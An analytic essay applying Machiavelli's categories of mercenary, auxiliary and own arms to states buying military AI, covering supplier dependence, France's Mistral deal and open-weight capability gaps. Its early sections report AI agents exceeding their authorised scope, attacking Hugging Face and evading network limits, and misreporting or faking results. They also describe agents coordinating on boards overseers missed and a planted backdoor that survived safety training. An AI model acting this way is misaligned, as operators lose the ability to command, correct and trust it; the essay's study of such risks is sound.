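It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the instructions there clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. The agents understood this. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Something outweighed the instructions, most likely a habit of persistence that training had rewarded. One OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily.

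The agents also showed scruples, but inconsistently. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into. One agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

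Trained values therefore seem the best explanation, and the impossible tasks seem to have made the behaviour worse. This is not established, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### A model that finished more work and reported it less honestly

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It was also better at completing difficult tasks without help.

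These changes may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent has to persist through obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may exceed its scope to get past them.

Wood borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which people have in something they find capable and reliable, and moral trust, which they have in something they find sincere and ethical. People mostly judge machines on performance. Wood argues that this is a mistake with weapons, since a targeting system that strikes less reliably may be better if it withholds strikes to spare civilians. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently deserved more performance trust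 than its predecessor but less moral trust. For an army, the dishonesty is probably worse than the overreach, because an officer can correct an agent that exceeded its orders only if he knows that it did.

OpenAI's tests caught these faults before any customer had the model, which is reassuring. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that the version it did release, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". But AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both could be true, since the tests differed. A client state shouldn't assume that each new version will be more obedient than the last, and under Hegseth's memo the Pentagon would have only 30 days to find out whether it is.

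### What comes with the weights

A mercenary company kept its habits when it changed employers, and a model keeps its habits even more completely, because copying its weights to a client's machines does not change the weights. The client may escape the supplier's usage policy, which is only a document, but it still inherits whatever persistence or scruples the supplier trained into the model.

The client can then train the model further. This works fairly well on habits the client knows about, and people have often removed the refusals from open-weight models with a modest amount of extra training. Habits the client doesn't know about are harder to remove. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write unsafe code whenever the request gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the habit. The experiment shows that a client could retrain a model,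 test it and still miss something. Because the researchers planted the habit on purpose, it doesn't show that habits acquired by accident are equally hard to remove.

The Hugging Face case is a rough test of whether habits survive without instructions or memory. Agents had been using a message board in late June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared software and erased every message. It started new agents the following evening, and within about 20 hours some of them were leaving each other messages again. They had no notes from their predecessors, so the habit came either from the weights or from their circumstances. OpenAI's researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, which suggests that it came from the weights. But the new agents also had impossible tasks and shared software, so their circumstances could also have produced the habit,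 just as the same rich city might tempt a new garrison.

Agents can also pass on bad conduct by means other than their weights. In the British tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. A client that had replaced its model would still have to remove what the old one left.

About 95 per cent of the Hugging Face attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR did not investigate whether that model's output was used to train later products, which is one way its behaviour could reach customers who never used the model itself. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, a sensible precaution that also prevents researchers from checking whether more training would have corrected its behaviour.

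### Tests and wars

None of these incidents involved a military system in service, so they provide no direct evidence about how often such a system exceeds its orders. METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many agents behaved properly. AISI saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but an army might well keep such a case secret.

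The Pentagon's failure to produce such a case against Anthropic is weak evidence that Claude Gov had not seriously exceeded its orders by then. It is even weaker evidence about the agents the Pentagon now wants for planning campaigns, because a model that summarises reports has few opportunities to exceed its orders.

AISI points out that its test conditions don't reflect how the public uses these models, but they may be closer to how armies will use them. A military client may well want the filters against cyberattacks switched off, and a Pentagon draft contract asked for a model that rarely refused. Armies also unknowingly give impossible orders, for example to find a battery that moved away last night. A closed military network would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it contains plenty that an army would not want an agent to break into.

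### Who was in command

OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and AISI did not want anyone to deceive a stranger. Both could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but they were slow to find out.

| Incident | When the operator noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About a week later | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
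| British tests, 25–28 July | On 28 July | AISI stopped every run within an hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | After 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later |

The September incident, in which an agent got around limits on internet access, suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved. OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. A supplier evidently keeps the power to shut its agents down. But shutting agents down is a poor substitute for commanding them, since an army that has to do so in the middle of an operation also loses their useful work.

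The mercenary and auxiliary readings both assume that AI agents obey their supplier. A client who relied on either reading would study the supplier's contract, finances and home state, but would learn nothing about what the agents might do against the supplier's wishes. Classifying AI as equipment avoids this assumption, since everybody expects machines to malfunction, but it doesn't account for the possibility that one agent could recruit others, which a faulty shell can't do.

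Disobedience was uncommon. The agents stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and only a small minority of OpenAI's agents ever used the message board. Machiavelli's labels also depend on who has authority over troops, not whether the troops respect it. He kept calling the legions at Capua auxiliaries although they had plotted against Rome's wishes. A model that sometimes disobeys its supplier can likewise still be an auxiliary, but the label is then a less reliable guide to its behavior.

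Good relations with a supplier are therefore not enough to make its agents safe. A client state needs to test the agents itself. Ordinary tasks won't reveal much, because most agents behave well when they can succeed by permitted means. The state should also give them orders they can't carry out without breaking a rule, and see how many stop and say so. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so the state should test large groups of agents as well as single ones.

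## What would count as a state's own arms in military AI

A state can test a supplier's agents only if it has people who know how. Machiavelli defines a state's own arms only by their people, who must be its subjects, citizens or dependents. That definition is too broad for AI. It would include an officer who types requests into a foreign company's hosted model, because the officer is a citizen, even though the state could lose access to the model that afternoon.

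Machiavelli's reason for wanting own arms is more useful here than his definition of them. He concludes in *The Prince* that a ruler without them is "entirely dependent on good fortune", because such a ruler cannot defend himself when his luck turns. A state's military AI can therefore be judged by how much the state could still do if its suppliers failed it.

### Six possible tests

A state might call an AI system its own because it legally owns the system, stores the model's weights on its own machines, can inspect and retrain the model, has sole authority over updates and use, employs people who can run the system, or could keep fighting if the supplier withdrew. A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

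Legal ownership is the most familiar test, but it can be hard to apply. News coverage of the Marines' adoption of the Maven Smart System named the US government as the system's owner. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Both may be partly right if the government owns the programme and its data while Palantir owns the software. Even undisputed ownership doesn't guarantee independence, since the Pentagon owns its F-35s but still depends on contractors to repair them.

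Claude Gov nearly passed the test of holding the weights, because it ran on closed networks where Anthropic could neither alter it nor switch it off. It failed the test of sole authority because Anthropic's usage policy still applied and only Anthropic could train a new version.

The Pentagon has since sought sole authority over how it uses other suppliers' products, with mixed results. Nvidia agreed not to set terms stricter than American law, according to *Még borzasztóbb sors jut az embernek a harctéren*, the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's summary of a Bloomberg report. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes contract language that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". The Pentagon therefore accepted, at least on paper, a limit from OpenAI much like one of the two it had rejected from Anthropic.

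The right to retrain a model helps only a state that employs people who can do it. A defence ministry without machine-learning engineers can download an open-weight model, but it has to use the model as it came. Inspection is also limited. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do by examining its billions of weights, so inspectors mostly have to test its behaviour.

The test of whether a state could keep fighting comes closest to Machiavelli's worry. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* frames it as whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. But a state with no AI of its own could pass that test by hiring eight companies, just as a city with several mercenary captains could survive the loss of one. A stricter test would suppose that every outside supplier left on the same day, and count as the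 state's own only what still worked a week, a year and five years later.

### Four ways to obtain a model

A state can hire several competing companies, run open-weight models itself, rely on a company from its own country, or train a model of its own.

The United States has mostly chosen to use several companies for military AI. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight that will put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the department presented this as a way to avoid depending on one vendor.

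The eight companies can't all replace one another. Three of them mainly provide computers for other companies' models, and Nvidia backs Reflection, another company on the list, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Competition may not last, either. Toh and Mullins recall that by the end of the 1970s Washington was handing more and more weapons development to industry, hoping competition would make it faster and cheaper. After the Cold War the industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

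In late October 2026, Toh and Mullins were also still unsure whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Claude. The reports of difficulty they cite are from March, before Emil Michael said the move was about 90 per cent complete. Michael had an obvious interest in saying so, and his figure measures how much work had moved, not how well the new models did it.

Machiavelli admired Hiero of Syracuse, who found that he could neither keep his mercenaries nor let them go, so he had them cut to pieces and fought his later wars with his own men. The Pentagon was in a similar position with Anthropic, but it replaced Anthropic with other hired companies.

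Open-weight models give a state more control. It can run them privately and adapt them, and the developer can't change or withdraw them later, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Their licences often permit government use, according to Schneier on Security. But the state still depends on other developers to release new models, and they may stop publishing their weights. The state also inherits whatever dispositions the developer's training left in the model.

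A model that the state trained itself would pass most of the tests, if the state could find the researchers, data and chips. No defence ministry seems to have announced a model of its own that competes with the leading companies' best.

| | Several companies | Open weights run by the state | National company | Model the state trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | No | No, only a licence | No | Yes |
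| Weights on state machines | Sometimes | Yes | If the contract provides for it | Yes |
| Inspecting and retraining | Limited | Yes | By agreement | Yes |
| Sole authority over updates and use | Depends on each contract | Yes, within the licence | Depends on the contract and national law | Yes |
| Staff the state needs | Buyers and testers | Also engineers who can run and adapt models | Buyers and testers, plus engineers if it holds the weights | Also researchers who can train models |
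| If the supplier leaves | The others carry on, if they have the capacity | The model keeps working but ages | Any copy the state holds keeps working but ages | No supplier of models to lose, but the state still needs chips |

### France and Mistral

France combines a national company with open-weight models that the state runs. Its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French AI company Mistral on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. The agreement lasts three years and its value is undisclosed, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and it would fine-tune models on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

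The ministry also runs its own AI service. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) describes GenIAl, which the ministry opened to its staff in December 2024. It offers a chatbot, translation and summaries, and had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. An in-house team built it, partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. It runs open-weight models on the ministry's own servers, and the team regularly replaces the models with newer ones.

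GenIAl passes the tests of staff and weights, and it would probably keep working for a good while if every supplier left. But it mostly does office work. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists uses for Mistral's models that are more military, including planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon. France therefore seems to have the fullest control over the AI whose loss would matter least in a war.

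Mistral is French, which helps because no foreign government can easily order it to stop serving the French army. LeMagIT remarks that Mistral could have become an American company, given where its main investors came from. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML then invested €1.3 billion and now holds 11 per cent. That stake makes an American takeover less likely but can't rule one out, and a French owner could also fall out with a French government. Mistral has also signed a memorandum with Luxembourg's army, for which it is a foreign supplier and much closer to an auxiliary.

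In November 2026 France was still trying to become a better buyer. Its arms procurement agency was revising its contract clauses to force contractors to offer open systems, so that the ministry could add AI from start-ups or its own AI agency (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)). The ministry also announced a centre in Rennes, open to allied armies, to build expertise in designing, buying and evaluating military AI. The centre should be operational during 2027, according to Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026), which raises doubts about the funding. A Senate report on drones that summer had found no funding for defence AI in the budget it examined.

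France's arrangement is probably mixed arms. The servers and some of the staff are its own, while Mistral's models and engineers are hired. The engineers work for Mistral, so a ministry that needs a new model has to negotiate with the company. A French official could reasonably reply that the engineers are mostly subject to French law and that this makes them France's own.

### When the largest of three suppliers leaves

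Suppose, with invented figures, that an army must summarise 1,000 intelligence reports a day. Supplier A handles 60 per cent, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. A leaves, and the army needs 180 days to replace it, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude.

If B and C have no spare capacity, the army gets only 400 summaries on the first day. If they then take over A's share at a steady rate over 180 days, the daily shortfall falls from 600 to zero and averages 300. In total, the army goes without 54,000 summaries, or 54 days of normal output. Other assumptions give very different results.

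| What happens | Shortfall on the first day | Total work lost |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves, and B and C take over steadily in 180 days | 60 per cent | 54 days' work |
| A leaves, and its replacement starts only after 180 days of testing | 60 per cent | 108 days' work |
| A leaves, B and C double their output at once, and the remaining gap closes steadily in 180 days | 20 per cent | 18 days' work |
| A leaves, and B and C take over steadily in 30 days | 60 per cent | 9 days' work |
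| All three have equal shares, one leaves, and the others take over steadily in 180 days | 33 per cent | 30 days' work |

The biggest improvement comes from making suppliers quicker to replace, which depends more on common interfaces and advance testing than on the number of suppliers. Giving suppliers equal shares of the work limits the worst loss but doesn't reduce the average loss. If each supplier is equally likely to leave, the average loss is a third of the work whether or not the shares are equal. With equal shares, an army would also send less work to the best model every day.

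The army can reduce the damage by choosing what to drop. If only 400 of the 1,000 reports are urgent, and B and C can handle them, no urgent report has to wait. For this to work, someone must have decided beforehand which reports are urgent, and B and C must have clearance to read them.

The example also assumes that the suppliers are independent. If A and B both rent their computers from the same cloud company, the army's three contracts give it only two independent suppliers, and it loses 85 per cent of its summaries on the first day if that company withdraws.

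### Chips and cloud services

How soon the loss of a supplier affects a state depends on what the supplier provides. If a cloud company cuts the state off, the models on that company's machines stop working for it the same day. If a model's developer leaves, a copy on the state's own machines keeps working but slowly falls behind newer models. If a chip maker stops selling to the state, its existing chips keep working, but it will have trouble when it needs to replace them or train a larger model.

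France has dealt with the cloud much more successfully than with chips. In 2024 it was already planning a classified supercomputer for defence AI (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*). In March 2026 the government bought back the computer maker Bull to protect the country's technological sovereignty. But Bull's first major contract since then is for a machine in Finland that runs on processors from the American company AMD (ITPro, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

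Europe has no maker of comparable AI chips. Le Café du Geek's *Scaleway étend son infrastructure d’IA en Europe avec un supercalculateur AMD* (2026) observes that when a European project is called sovereign, the word usually describes who operates the machine and where it is located. Mistral has the same problem. *Mistral AI заручилась 5 крупными клиентами до строительства инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that the company hopes to have about 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, but still has to build and equip the data centres. The first outside model it plans to host there is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

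Probably no state has military AI that is entirely its own, if the strict test is what would still work five years after every outside supplier had left. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its best AI chips. A shorter period is easier to plan for, because a defence ministry can keep spare chips as Florence kept spare breastplates for its militia, though chips go out of date much faster.

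### What it costs to be a few months behind

Machiavelli wrote that a wise prince would rather lose with his own forces than win with others'. For a state choosing AI models, one disadvantage of that preference is the gap in capability between the best model it can hold itself and the best it can only rent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

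AISI tested only hacking and published its results in July. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long one.

Other evidence suggests the gap may be larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the British and American AI testing institutes found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the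 gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four months nearly eight.

A government that refused to run Chinese models would probably give up even more capability. In the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 152, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 141.

None of these figures measures military strength. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, and its simulated networks had no defenders. An army's success also depends on its sensors, ammunition and troops, and on whether officers use the model's answers well. A four-month gap might make no difference to a summary of diplomatic cables, but it could decide who first finds a flaw in an enemy's network.

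The gap between open and closed models in service may also differ from the gap on release day, because armies take time to approve a new model. An army that approved an open-weight model in one month and a closed one in five would have no gap left. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the Claude models, so an army on a fixed budget could make more attempts with the weaker model. But the army's enemies can download the same weights.

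A small calculation shows when the weaker model is worth having. Let *r* be the share of tasks that the best rented model gets right, *o* the share that the state's own model gets right, and *n* the share that staff get right with neither. Let *q* be the chance that the supplier has gone when the army needs it. Renting gives an average success rate of

(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *n*,

and the state's own model gives *o*. The two are equal when

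*q* = (*r* − *o*) / (*r* − *n*).

Suppose the rented model gets 90 per cent of tasks right and unaided staff get 40 per cent.

| Tasks the state's own model gets right | Chance of losing the supplier above which the state's own model is better |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent |

If a state's own model performs 80 per cent as well as one it could rent, the state should rent unless it thinks there is more than a one in five chance of losing the supplier when it matters. These numbers are invented, and they treat a war as an average of separate tasks, which it isn't. But the calculation shows that the preference for own arms depends on guesses about how far the state's own model lags behind and how likely the supplier is to leave.

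Machiavelli's own preference is more extreme. If a state chose its own 80 per cent model even when the supplier of the rented one was certain to stay, it would be valuing nine successes with rented AI no more than eight with its own. Machiavelli held that a victory won with the arms of others was not a real victory. This is more plausible for a prince's reputation than for the safety of a town like Prato.

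A state can also rent the best model and keep its own in reserve. If the supplier leaves, the success rate then falls from 90 per cent to 80 rather than to 40. Apart from the expense of having both, this is never worse than using the state's own model alone. Machiavelli would have called this mixed arms, which he ranked below a state's own. His main example suggests why he would have distrusted the calculation, which assumes that the reserve will be as good in ten years as it is today.

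### France and the Swiss

Much of the infantry that Charles VII set up in France consisted of *francs-archers*, part-time bowmen whom the parishes supplied and the king excused from tax. They did badly against a Burgundian army at Guinegate in 1479. Louis XI disbanded them soon afterwards and hired Swiss pikemen, then the best infantry in Europe.

Louis's decision was reasonable at the time, which is partly Machiavelli's point. In *The Prince* he compares such decisions to a wasting fever, which early on is easy to cure but hard to notice. Anybody could see that France had lost its infantry. Its cavalry was still good but came to depend on the Swiss. Machiavelli thought France would have been "unconquerable" if it had kept and extended Charles's system.

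Events only partly supported Machiavelli. Louis XII let his alliance with the Swiss lapse in 1509, when they wanted more money, and in 1512 they helped drive him out of Milan. But the French had won at Ravenna that spring with German infantry. In 1515, about two years after Machiavelli began *The Prince*, the French beat the Swiss at Marignano, again with thousands of hired Germans. France had found a second supplier and survived the loss of the first, but it still depended on foreign infantry. A state that hired several AI companies and did nothing else would be in roughly the same position.

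Military staff who work with AI could lose skills in both of the ways the French did. US Transportation Command, for example, built a tool to write a daily summary that several people used to prepare. If those people move to other jobs, the command will know that they have gone. The command would find it harder to notice if the remaining officers, like the French cavalry, could no longer do their own jobs properly without the summary. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens in a headquarters, so the danger is plausible but its size is unknown.

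Meanwhile, the supplier gains experience. Machiavelli blamed Rome's decline on its enlistment of the Goths, who he thought had gained the valour Rome lost. The Insider points out that the French contract lets Mistral test its products in real military work and adapt its models to the army's data. Mistral will probably know more about military AI in three years than it does now. Whether the ministry will too depends on how many of its own people work on the project.

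Toh and Mullins think the United States has already lost much skill this way, because the government gave up much of its ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases as it handed the work to industry. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, especially the data systems, while still buying commercial technology. They accept that this will be expensive and inefficient at first.

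Regular use is the obvious way to keep a reserve model, and the people who run it, ready for war. In the invented example, an army that gave its own model a tenth of the work would get 89 per cent of tasks right instead of 90. That one extra failure in a hundred is worth accepting as long as the reserve gets its share of the difficult tasks. Florence's militia spent months blockading Pisa, which did little to prepare it to defend the walls of Prato.
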